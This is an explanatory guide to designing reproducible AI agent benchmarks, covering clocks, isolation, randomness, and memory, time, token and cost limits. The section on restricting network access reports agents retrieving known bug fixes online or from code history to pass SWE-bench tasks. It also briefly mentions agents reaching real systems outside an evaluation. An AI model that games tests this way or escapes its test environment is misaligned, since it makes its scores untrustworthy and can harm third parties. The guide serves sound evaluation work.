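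Shifted clocks avoid these problems but can conflict with systems that use the real time. A security certificate issued in April isn't valid yet on a machine set to March, so secure connections that depend on it fail. Time-based one-time login codes also stop matching. If the shop forgot to shift the clock on the agent's machine, the agent could see March in the orders database and April in its terminal. It might then refuse the refund or conclude that it was in a test.

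Programs written for a test can avoid reading the computer's clock. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks at construction companies, the harness supplies the time as a setting. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026), which concerns an older kind of software agent, recommends also handling delays and timeouts through the simulator instead of having the program pause on its own. The shop can build its payment replica this way. Its orders database is existing software that reads the computer's clock in many places, so shifting the clock is more practical there.

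Delays of less than a second can matter too. After the agent presses "refund", the page might still show "paid" for a moment, so the agent may press the button again. Many modern sites update the status without reloading the page, so waiting for the page to load doesn't help. Lu and colleagues therefore wait for network requests to stop, but they don't measure how much this changes agents' scores.

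### Simulated time

Some tasks require the agent to track time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone environment with email, messaging, a calendar and other apps. In one, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

The benchmark runs on Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE), software that keeps a simulated clock and a queue of future events. An event, such as an incoming email, can have a fixed time or follow another event after a set delay. It can also depend on a condition. For example, a driver cancels a ride only if the agent has booked one. The clock keeps running while the model generates a response. If the agent has nothing to do, it can call a wait tool, and the simulation jumps from event to event, so a task that would take hours in reality can finish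 in minutes.

For actions with a required delay, the scoring code accepts anything from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late. In the cab example, the agent would have to place the order between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after its message.

Counting thinking time greatly affected scores. The table compares three reasoning settings of GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) on tasks that require long series of actions and tasks with time limits.

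| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Long series of actions (%) | Time limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

More reasoning helped the model choose the right actions but made it miss the deadlines. Froger and colleagues then repeated the timed tasks without counting the time the models took to generate responses. GPT-5 at the high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

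The result that matters depends on the agent's job. A customer waiting in a chat window will notice a four-minute delay, but nobody will notice it if the agent processes refunds overnight. The tester should decide which situation the test represents before seeing the scores.

Measured thinking time also depends on the provider's servers. ARE stops the simulated clock during each model call and then advances it by the generation time, so that outages and rate limits don't count against an agent. Responses may still take longer on a busy afternoon than at night. The shop could instead advance the clock by a fixed amount for each token. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 1,500-token plan would always take 30 seconds. This would make the test more repeatable, but it would no longer measure how quickly the provider serves the model.

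In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, the clock moves only when the agent acts, and new events arrive together each simulated morning, according to *ARE* (2025), an earlier report on Meta's platform. The agent therefore doesn't miss sales by taking longer to think.

### When an event should happen

Some messages in *OSWORLD 2.0* arrive mid-task. In one task, for example, a new email arrives while the agent is preparing an expense claim. Agents can miss such information, and the paper lists this among the main reasons they fail.

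Which agent passes can depend on the rule that triggers the message. Suppose the customer with order 1047 writes again to say the parcel has arrived and no refund is needed. Agent A takes 10 seconds per action and agent B takes 60. Both would issue the refund as their fifth action and finish with their sixth.

| Rule | Agent A, refund due at 0:50 | Agent B, refund due at 5:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives at 3:30 | Has already paid and finished | Can still stop |
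| Message arrives after the third action | Can still stop (message at 0:30) | Can still stop (message at 3:00) |
| No message, but the refund is due within two minutes | On time | Too late |

A fixed time favors the slow agent when new information cancels the job, and the fast agent when there is a deadline. If the scoring code requires that no refund exists at the end, agent A fails under the first rule for paying the refund before it could have known about the parcel. The scoring code should fail an agent only if it paid after the message arrived.

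Sending the message after a set number of actions removes the effect of an agent's speed, so it suits a test of whether agents notice and use new information. But it creates another bias, because agents can do different amounts of work in one action. One agent might look up the order, the payment and the policy with a single script, which counts as one action, while another looks them up separately in three. A message sent after the third action would then reach the two agents at different points in the task.

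Tying the message to the agent's progress is usually fairer, for example by sending it when the agent first reads order 1047, whichever tool it uses. The trigger must be a step that every valid solution includes, or some agents will never receive the message.

In Gaia2's tests of adaptability, the change comes after the agent tells the user it has finished the first part of the task. On tasks with a known solution, the harness can check that part and continue only if it is correct. This saves money on trials that have already failed, but agents that make an early mistake never face the change, so these trials don't measure how well they adapt.

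The tester also has to decide whether to notify the agent of the event. ARE can notify the agent only of the user's messages, also of things like incoming emails and calendar changes, or of everything that happens. Even with the same timing, an email is harder to catch if the agent has to open the inbox to find it.

### Restricting network access

Testers can keep useful resources available without opening the whole internet.

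| Method | What it provides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned packages | Exact versions of all software the task installs | Someone pins the main package but not the packages it depends on |
| Local mirror | A stored copy of a software library or a set of documents | The copy lacks a file that a valid solution needs |
| Recorded responses | The same reply to the same request in every trial | A new request has no recorded reply |
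| List of permitted addresses | Access to chosen sites and nothing else | A permitted site changes or contains the answer |

Ishmam and Marino rejected the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, as a source of recorded responses for testing agents because pages outside the archive return errors and the archive limits how many requests a visitor can make. *CFAgentBench* instead keeps a frozen, read-only store of replies from the few outside services its tasks need. If an agent makes a reasonable request that such a store doesn't cover, the harness should record an infrastructure failure, not a mistake by the agent.

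Restricting access also keeps agents from looking up the answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured this for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The tests used SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, benchmarks built from real software bugs that developers have since fixed. The fixes are therefore often online, and some copies of the software also include them in the code history.

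Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 trials by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor didn't know which trials had passed. It found that the agent had looked up the fix online in 57% of the trials and searched the code history for it in 9%. In 63% of the successful trials, the agent had used a retrieved fix.

The company then reran both benchmarks with tighter restrictions. The harness replaced the code history with a single starting version and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked all internet access except to listed sites for downloading software packages.

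| SWE-bench Pro | Standard test (%) | Restricted test (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 |

Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, lost less than one point. The restrictions also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from ninth to last of 18 model configurations, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting rose from fifteenth to eighth.

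An agent that retrieves an answer might also have been able to find it alone. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, then about 55% of all tasks were solved that way, but its score fell by only 14 points. The model could probably have solved most of those bugs without help.

The experiment applied both restrictions together, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from restricting the code history and how much from restricting the internet. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping, so the size of the drop also depends on the instructions. Cursor's old copies of the benchmark also contributed, because they contained later code history that SWE-bench's developers have since removed from theirs.

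An agent with restricted network access can still find clues to a fix. In one Multilingual task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the machine had a newer version without the bug. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. Pinning jq to a version from before the fix would have removed that clue. Package download sites can also contain answers, since the next release of a library may include the fix. A local mirror with nothing newer than the bug is safer than access to the live site.

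### Do restrictions make the test unrealistic?

Developers use the internet, and an agent that finds an existing fix may be doing what an employer wants. Blocking its internet access could also penalize good habits, such as reading the documentation before changing unfamiliar code. Some of the drop in Cursor's study could have come from losing access to documentation. The very small drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect is minor, but a newer model might rely on documentation more.

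The objection is weaker for bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A developer facing a new bug can search manuals and discussions of similar problems but can't copy a fix that doesn't exist yet. Testing an agent on an old bug with full internet access therefore gives it access to a fix that it wouldn't have on the job. Jain accepts that open access is appropriate when the test is meant to measure how well an agent uses all the resources available to it. Whoever reports the score should say which ability it measures.

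For coding tasks, a good compromise is to store documentation from before the fix on a local mirror. Testers can also use private code whose fixes were never public, as Cursor does in its benchmark. Cursor has a commercial interest in promoting the use of private code, though its study's findings were least favorable to its own model.

Isolation also protects third parties: in July 2026, agents in an evaluation reached real systems outside the test.

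The refund agent doesn't need the open web, so its machine should have no direct internet connection, and its calls to the model should go through the harness. The shop also has to switch off any web search that the model provider runs on its own servers, because a firewall around the agent's machine can't block it. Before each run, a script on that machine should try to open a public website and stop the run if the site loads.

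### Seeding the world

A controlled copy may use random numbers to create fictional customers, order search results or delay a reply, so the tester should start its random number generator from a fixed seed. *CFAgentBench* also calculates record IDs from the records' contents, so an ID doesn't depend on when the harness created the record. An automatic check builds each application's data twice and requires the two builds to match byte for byte.

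A single seed isn't enough if every part of the environment shares one random number generator. Suppose the shop's search page and its simulated customers draw numbers from the same sequence. An agent that searches twice instead of once uses up an extra number, so the customers then behave differently even though the seed is the same. Giving each part its own generator prevents this.

Timing can also make runs with the same seed differ. ARE's environment is deterministic for a given starting state and seed, but its clock runs while the model generates a response. If the model takes nine seconds to produce a plan in one trial and twelve to produce the same plan in another, an email may arrive after the agent's next action in the first trial but before it in the second.

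A deterministic environment can help explain failures as well as repeat them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They could then compare a successful trial with a failed one and find the last state the two shared. When the failed trial went wrong after that state, the agent had most often opened the wrong item's page. On a site that changed at random, an agent might instead have failed because it saw different search results.

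### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the output

In the earlier experiment with 1,000 identical requests, server load changed the output at temperature 0 because it changed the order in which numbers were added, and rounding makes a sum depend on that order. In an example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

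A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. When a server has many requests to process together, it can give each sum to one processor core. When it has few, it may split a sum across cores that would otherwise be idle and then combine the results. The total can then differ slightly from what a single core would produce. Usually this has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first.

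Renting a private server doesn't remove this variation by itself. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models on their own servers, and the outputs still varied at temperature 0. For one of the two, DeepSWE-preview, half of the pairs of trials had diverged by the 5th token at the normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. Since the trials were hundreds of tokens long or more, the lower temperature only delayed the divergence.

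Thinking Machines changed the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that such options reduce speed by about 33% and that commercial providers do not guarantee identical output.

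Even with these options, moving to different hardware can change the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences when the number or version of GPUs changed. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because an early rounding difference could change the chain of thought.

Identical output across runs is useful for finding a bug in the harness, but not for estimating a pass rate. If the agent and the environment are both fully deterministic, running the refund task 20 times gives no more information than running it once.

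Temperature 0 also changes what the test measures. Suppose an agent passes if it checks for an earlier refund and fails if it pays at once. With normal sampling, it checks 60% of the time on one task and 40% on another. At temperature 0, it would always pass the first task and always fail the second. The average is still 50%, but it now depends much more on which tasks the tester chose. Evan Miller, a researcher quoted in *GYROval*, warns that lowering the temperature can bias the score or increase this kind of variation, which repeated runs can't average out.

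The shop should therefore test the agent at the temperature it will use with customers and draw a fresh sample in each trial.

### Model updates, simulated customers and judges

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) links every result to a record that includes the model's identifier, the prompt and the versions of the environment and scoring code. This record shows when the model changes from one named version to another, but not when the provider updates it under the same name. If the provider offers dated versions, the shop should use one instead of a general name that always points to the newest version.

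Rerunning last month's agent, unchanged, alongside the new one reveals an update more reliably than comparing a few answers from this week and last week, because wording varies even without an update. If the old agent passed 80% of a large set of tasks last month and passes 65% now, something outside its code has probably changed. Alternating trials of the two agents on the same day also makes it less likely that an update affects only one of them.

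Simulated customers also add randomness, and an update to the model behind them can shift scores. The shop should use one fixed simulator for every agent, preferably a downloadable model that it runs itself, so no provider can update it. Even a deterministic simulator will reply differently if one agent asks for "your order number" and another asks "which order is this about?"

Models that judge the results need the same care. Froger and colleagues tried three models in Gaia2's scoring code on 450 trials that people had labeled. The models agreed with 96% to 98% of the labels overall, but Llama 3.3 70B accepted 95% of the successful trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each accepted 89%. A tester who switched judges between two runs could mistake that difference for a change in the agent.

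To find out where the remaining variation comes from, the shop can replace the agent with a script that always sends the same messages and actions. If 20 runs of the script without a customer end in different states, something in the environment still varies. If the end states differ only after the simulated customer is added, the variation comes from the customer. The shop can then rescore one saved trial 20 times to see whether the judge's score changes.

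## Setting limits on memory, time, steps and money

Suppose the shop runs its script 20 times to send the same refund, and the 14th run stops halfway because the test machine runs out of memory. That run had the same starting state, clock and script actions as the other 19, but it hit a memory limit that nobody at the shop had chosen.

Testers set limits for three purposes, and each purpose needs different values. Some limits keep the test stable. For example, a memory limit on each trial stops one runaway program from crashing the others on the same machine, and a sensible agent should never reach it. Other limits are part of the task. If a shop promises customers an answer within five minutes, an agent that takes eight has failed. Limits on model fees or refunds can also cap how much money a mistake costs.

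A limit chosen for one purpose causes problems when it unintentionally changes what the test measures. A ten-minute limit set to save money also penalizes slow agents, even if speed doesn't matter because the shop processes its refunds overnight.

### What a tester can limit

| Resource | What enforces the limit | What happens at the limit | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Container software | It kills a program or the whole container | A brief spike ends a healthy run |
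| Processor time | Container software | Programs run more slowly | The trial then runs out of time |
| Disk space | Container software or the file system | Programs can't save files | The error message may not mention the disk |
| Elapsed time | Harness | The trial stops | Slow model servers use up the time |
| Steps | Harness | The agent can't act again | One step may hold one action or ten |
| Tokens | Harness | The agent can't call the model again | Harnesses count tokens differently |
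| Money | Harness, model provider or payment company | Further calls or payments fail | Prices change |
| Calls to a service | The service | It refuses further calls for a while | Parallel trials share one allowance |

Limits in the harness are often approximate. The harness in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of tests of chip-design code, checks the budget only between calls, so it doesn't interrupt a call that exceeds the limit. If an agent with a ten-minute limit started a four-minute command after nine and a half minutes, the trial would last thirteen and a half minutes. A second limit on each command reduces the overshoot. The evaluation in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a new language model, allowed one hour per task and 180 seconds per command.

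### How memory limits change scores

A container has a guaranteed memory allocation, which the machine reserves for it, and a hard limit, at which the machine kills it. If both are 2 GB, the machine will kill a refund trial that normally uses 1.6 GB but briefly needs 2.1 GB while the browser opens a page, even if 30 GB is free. With the same guarantee and a hard limit of 6 GB, the trial uses the extra 0.1 GB and continues.

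*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the task's recommended resources and never let it use more, while the leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

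In an experiment published in February 2026, the engineers ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Hard limit | Infrastructure failures | Change in score from strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the specification | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
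| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the specification, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly moved because most trials that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure failures dropped by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. Agents were now succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

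In one of the tasks, bn-fit-modify, a tight memory limit favors one legitimate approach over another. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, which represents how several variables affect each other's probabilities. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the calculations themselves with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory and works under the tight limit.

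The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten trials each.

### Choosing the guarantee and the hard limit

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task, with a gap between them wide enough to absorb spikes but narrow enough that the extra room doesn't raise scores. The shop could find suitable settings in five steps.

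1. Run the reference solution and the scoring code several times, and record the most memory they use. Set the guarantee comfortably above that. When Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired Terminal-Bench, they aimed for at least 1.5 times the observed need.
2. Run several agents with the hard limit at one, two, three and five times the guarantee, and once with no hard limit. Keep everything else the same.
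3. Record the pass rate and the share of infrastructure failures at each setting.
4. Choose a hard limit at which most of the crashes have disappeared but the pass rate is still close to the one under the strictest setting.
5. Publish both numbers and the method of enforcement.

For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic settled on a hard limit of three times the specification, which removed almost two thirds of the infrastructure failures.

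The fourth step needs a definition of "close". Anthropic's criterion is that the two scores differ by no more than noise, but a small test is noisy. With 100 trials per setting and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so a real effect of six points could easily go unnoticed. The shop should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept, such as two points, and run enough trials to detect it.

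Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether a factor of three suits other benchmarks, or whether resource limits change how different companies' models rank. The engineers saw the effect in several Anthropic models, though its size varied, and didn't rigorously test other companies' models. Terminal-Bench specifies both processor cores and memory, and the main results don't separate their effects.

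The specification was also an inconsistent baseline. Buchanan and colleagues found that task writers had based the budgets on their own usage and sometimes set them too tightly. Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, changes the memory setting of seven tasks.

A study by another company suggests that the effect isn't specific to Claude. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran models from several developers on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without its memory and time limits. Removing both limits together raised pass rates by roughly 5% to 10%, so memory may account for only part of the increase.

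A machine can also slow a container down instead of killing it. *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes a test that replayed the memory use of three agent sessions, which together needed about 1,233 MB when only 1,100 MB was available. Without any control, the operating system killed one of the two low-priority sessions. When a controller delayed those sessions' requests for memory, all three finished, and the high-priority session took only 2.8% longer. In a timed test, however, a slowed session may fail by running out of time.

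### Time limits and slow servers

Suppose a refund trial has a ten-minute limit and needs 40 model calls and two minutes of tool time. If each call takes 6 seconds, the trial ends after six minutes. On a busy afternoon, when each call takes 13 seconds, the same trial needs ten minutes and 40 seconds, so the agent fails because it exceeds the limit.

Anthropic's engineers have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably for this reason, but they haven't measured the effect. They suggest running public tests at several times and on several days. This averages out some of the noise, but it doesn't help an agent whose provider is always slow.

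Time limits can have a large effect on scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. When they extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original, most of that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly helped the models finish sooner, but the standard test alone could not distinguish this from helping them solve harder problems.

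Developers sometimes replace a benchmark's limits with their own. In *Motif 3*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave their model at least two hours for every Terminal-Bench 2.1 task. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but the score isn't comparable with one obtained under the standard limits.

Slow model servers affect some agents more than others. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, includes runs of six models with time limits between 1/128 and 1/2 of the full limit. Across these limits, the median GPT run spent 93% to 99% of its time in model calls, compared with 32% to 73% for the Claude models. Part of the difference may be because the GPT models started more jobs in the background, which lets the model continue while a program runs.

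If model calls took twice as long, a run that spends 96% of its time on them would take 1.96 times as long, while one that spends 50% would take 1.5 times as long. A slower test machine would slow the second run more. The harness should therefore record model time and tool time separately.

The clock should also run only while the agent is working on the task. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, excludes the time for preparing the task, starting the agent and scoring the result. Its times apply only to the period of the test, since providers can later change the speed of their models. If a time limit excludes time spent waiting for the model, a token budget can stop trials that go on too long.

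### What counts as a step

Slow servers do not affect a step limit, but the amount of work in a step can vary widely. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, a benchmark of long office tasks, some agents could send several actions in one step and others only one. The table gives averages per task under a 500-step limit.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps | Actions | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | $72 |
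| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 191 | 191 | 260,000 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 161 | 597 | 150,000 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 318 | 318 | 151,000 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 95 | 150 | 37,000 | $26 |

With several actions per step, Opus 4.7 took almost twice as many actions in about half the steps. With one action per step, it used 318 steps on average, so a limit of 150 would have been much tighter for that version. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so its failures had little to do with the limit. Epoch AI reports scores on this benchmark at 500 steps and records each run's step limit and tool setting in its data, so readers can check whether two results are comparable.

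*OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, notes that each harness counts steps and tokens in its own units, so comparisons between harnesses are only approximate.

Doubling the step limit can also more than double the cost. If each step adds *a* tokens to the conversation and the model processes the whole conversation at every step, *n* steps require

a + 2a + … + na = an(n + 1)/2

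tokens. Fifteen steps take 120a tokens, and thirty take 465a, or nearly four times as many. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports this kind of growth in practice. When the researchers raised the limit from 15 messages to 30 and then 50, token use often increased more than proportionally.

### Counting tokens and dollars

Providers usually charge less for text that they have already processed in an earlier call and stored in a cache. Testers therefore have to decide how to count it. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing agents that speed up programs, puts the common methods into one formula:

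C = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃

Here T₁ is the number of new input tokens, T₂ the number of repeated input tokens and T₃ the number of output tokens. The weights w determine how much each kind counts. Suppose a refund trial has 8,000 new input tokens, 45,000 repeated ones and 2,000 output tokens.

| Method | Weights (new, repeated, output) | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|
| Billed | 1, 0.1, 1 | 14,500 |
| Effective | 1, 0, 1 | 10,000 |
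| Total | 1, 1, 1 | 55,000 |

With a cap of 20,000 tokens, this trial would finish under the first two methods and stop early under the third. Even the "billed" count isn't enough to calculate the bill, because output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens.

A cap in dollars lets a tester compare models that divide text into tokens differently, but it gives cheap models more room. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested agents on 160 bookkeeping tasks with caps from $1 to $50. To turn a cap of B dollars into tokens, they assumed that 90% of the tokens would be input, at a price of p dollars per million, and 10% output, at c dollars per million:

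tokens = 1,000,000 × B / (0.9p + 0.1c)

A $1 cap gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 71,000 tokens and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 about 645,000. A dollar cap is fair for a business comparing what it can buy, but it is a poor way to compare the models' abilities. A price cut would also change the test, since the same cap would buy more tokens. Reports should give the cap in both dollars and tokens, with the token prices and the date.

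Unequal spending limits don't always spoil a comparison. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared its own agent, which had a limit of $5 per task, with OpenAI's Codex, which had no spending limit. None of its agent's trials in that comparison reached $5, so the limit didn't cut any short.

### One budget or a curve

Imagine that the shop is choosing between two agents and tests each with two spending caps.

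| Cap per trial | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 35% |
| $5 | 55% | 65% |

A test with a $1 budget would put agent A 15 points ahead, and a test with a $5 budget would put agent B 10 points ahead. Both results would be correct, but each would mislead a shop that planned to use the other budget.

With both results, the shop can work out which agent costs less. Suppose every trial spends its full cap and each failure costs X dollars in employee time. Agent A with the $1 cap then costs 1 + 0.50X dollars per refund on average, and agent B with the $5 cap costs 5 + 0.35X. The two costs are equal when X is about 27. If an employee can fix a failed refund for $10, the shop should choose agent A, even though agent B can complete more refunds.

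Real agents can swap ranks in the same way. The scores below come from the experiment by Benchek and colleagues and give the average share of grading criteria each model met.

| Cap per task | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 11.8% | 47.2% |
| $5 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| $10 | 48.5% | 51.8% |
| $50 | 55.2% | 51.9% |

Muse Spark led until the spending cap reached somewhere between $10 and $50. At the highest cap, Fable led by about three points but cost an average of $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on several benchmarks, found that the highest-scoring agent is rarely the most efficient, and *OSWORLD 2.0* relates its own cost results to that finding.

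The shape of the curve also helps explain failures. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't yet reached the agent's limit. If the curve is flat, a larger budget probably won't help. In the extended runs by Buchanan and colleagues, small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks with more time but leveled off below the stronger agents.

The token budget matters most in safety tests, where a low limit can hide a dangerous ability. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. AISI found that about 8% of the tasks in one set were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million.

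A fixed budget still helps track progress over time. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the institute uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. The cap lowers scores but keeps them comparable. Without it, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate the estimate.

Testers can plot an agent's score against its budget from a single set of runs. They run each agent once per task with a large budget, record when each trial ends, and then calculate which trials would have finished under a smaller one. *OfficeTown* (2026) counts a trial as zero until the turn on which it ended and gives it its final score from then on. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies the same idea to spending in tests of security agents. Because every point comes from the same trials, chance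 differences between separate runs don't distort the curve.

This shortcut assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with less money. An agent told it has only $1 may skip checks or submit a rough answer, so the calculated curve could be too low at small budgets. The shortcut also counts a trial as a failure if the agent had already reached the right state but hadn't stopped. The shop should run a few trials with a real $1 cap to see how far off the calculation is.

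Comparing trials that used many tokens with trials that used few, all under a single cap, doesn't produce a valid curve of score against token budget, because hard tasks take more tokens and agents still fail them more often. Benchek and colleagues found that agents often scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, although raising the cap improved their scores.

### Should the agent know its budget?

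An agent can adjust its work to a time limit only if the harness shows it the limit. In *OWE-Bench*, the instructions stated the time limit, and changing it affected both how long the agents worked and how well they scored. If the limit is hidden, an agent handling a refund may still be checking the order history when the harness stops it, even though it could have issued the refund in time.

Benchek and colleagues told their agents at every step how many tokens remained. Three models scored slightly higher with a visible limit of 5 million tokens than with no limit. The researchers suggest that a visible limit encourages a model to settle on an answer instead of continuing to explore after finding its best one. But the agents either had a limit and knew about it or had no limit at all, so a tester would need a third group with a hidden limit of the same size to separate the effect of the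 limit from the effect of knowing about it.

Telling the agent its budget also makes planning part of the test. An agent that handles refunds well but paces itself badly will lose points, which is appropriate only if it will face the same limits when deployed. The shop should give the agent the budget information it will have in real use, worded identically for every agent.

Agents also need accurate information about the machine. Buchanan and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which software builds started too many parallel jobs and ran out of memory. The developer Z.ai had already fixed this by reducing the number of processor cores visible inside the container.

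### Failed trial or invalid trial?

When a trial hits a limit, the tester should count it if the agent could have avoided the limit with the resources it was promised. If the equipment didn't provide those resources, the trial is invalid and the harness should run it again.

| What ended the trial | How to count it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The container went over its hard limit | Agent failure | Does the reference solution stay well below the limit? |
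| The container died while using less than its guarantee | Infrastructure failure | Had the whole machine run out of memory? |
| The agent used up its time, steps or tokens | Score the state it left and record which limit it hit | Were the model servers unusually slow? |
| The model provider had an outage | Infrastructure failure | Did other trials fail at the same time? |
| The scoring code ran out of time | Infrastructure failure; score the saved state again | Did the agent leave something running that slowed the check? |
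| The agent tried to exceed its refund limit | Agent failure | Which payment did it attempt? |
| The money for the whole experiment ran out | Missing result | Which tasks were left? |

The first and fourth rows of the table follow *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make software faster. It excludes runs interrupted by a provider's failure but scores runs in which the agent's own actions used up the memory.

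Practice varies more for trials that run out of time. Wiedmann and colleagues gave these trials no score, while Buchanan and colleagues graded the state the agent had left, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed. In the refund task, an agent that runs out of time while checking its work may already have issued the refund and sent the email, so scoring the end state makes sense. In the APEX-Accounting tests, which require a written answer, an agent that reaches its limit gets a final chance to submit it and scores zero if it doesn't.

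*Scientific Agents* (2026) reports token-limit stops and timeouts separately, because combining them would exaggerate the effect of the token limit. Testers can also use the separate counts to decide which limit to change.

Excluding trials with infrastructure failures can bias the results. Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27% of the original trials from their failure analysis because of such failures. Like leaving out blocked tasks on live websites, this gives a higher pass rate than counting those trials as failures. The excluded trials may also differ from the rest, for example if agents that use a lot of memory crash weak machines more often. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by counting every failure against the agent, whatever its cause, so nobody can raise a score by discarding trials. But their method also lowers an agent's score for disk errors it didn't cause.

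Rerunning invalid trials is better than either method, as long as the tester writes down the acceptable reasons in advance. The *ZGCM-1* evaluation allowed reruns only for infrastructure failures declared beforehand and for timeouts in the scoring code, always with identical settings. Without such a rule, a tester may look harder for excuses to rerun trials when a favored agent fails. The tester should still report how many trials of each agent needed a rerun.

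### Rate limits and real charges on live services

The owner of a live service sets some of its limits. Suppose the payment company's test mode accepts 100 calls per minute. If the shop runs 20 trials at once and each makes 10 calls per minute, the service will refuse about half of them. An agent that twice waits a minute before retrying loses two of its ten minutes because of the other trials. The harness should run no more than ten such trials at a time, or give each trial a separate account if the company allows it. But if a single agent uses up the allowance by getting stuck in a loop, the failure is the agent's fault.

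The budget should also include charges for paid services. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the spending cap on one benchmark covers paid searches as well as model tokens, and searches made up a substantial part of the cost of several agents' runs. Model fees alone can make frequent repetition too expensive. At $72 per task, one run of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks with Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800. If the money may run out before all the tasks are finished, the tester should run them in random order so that the finished ones are still a fair sample.

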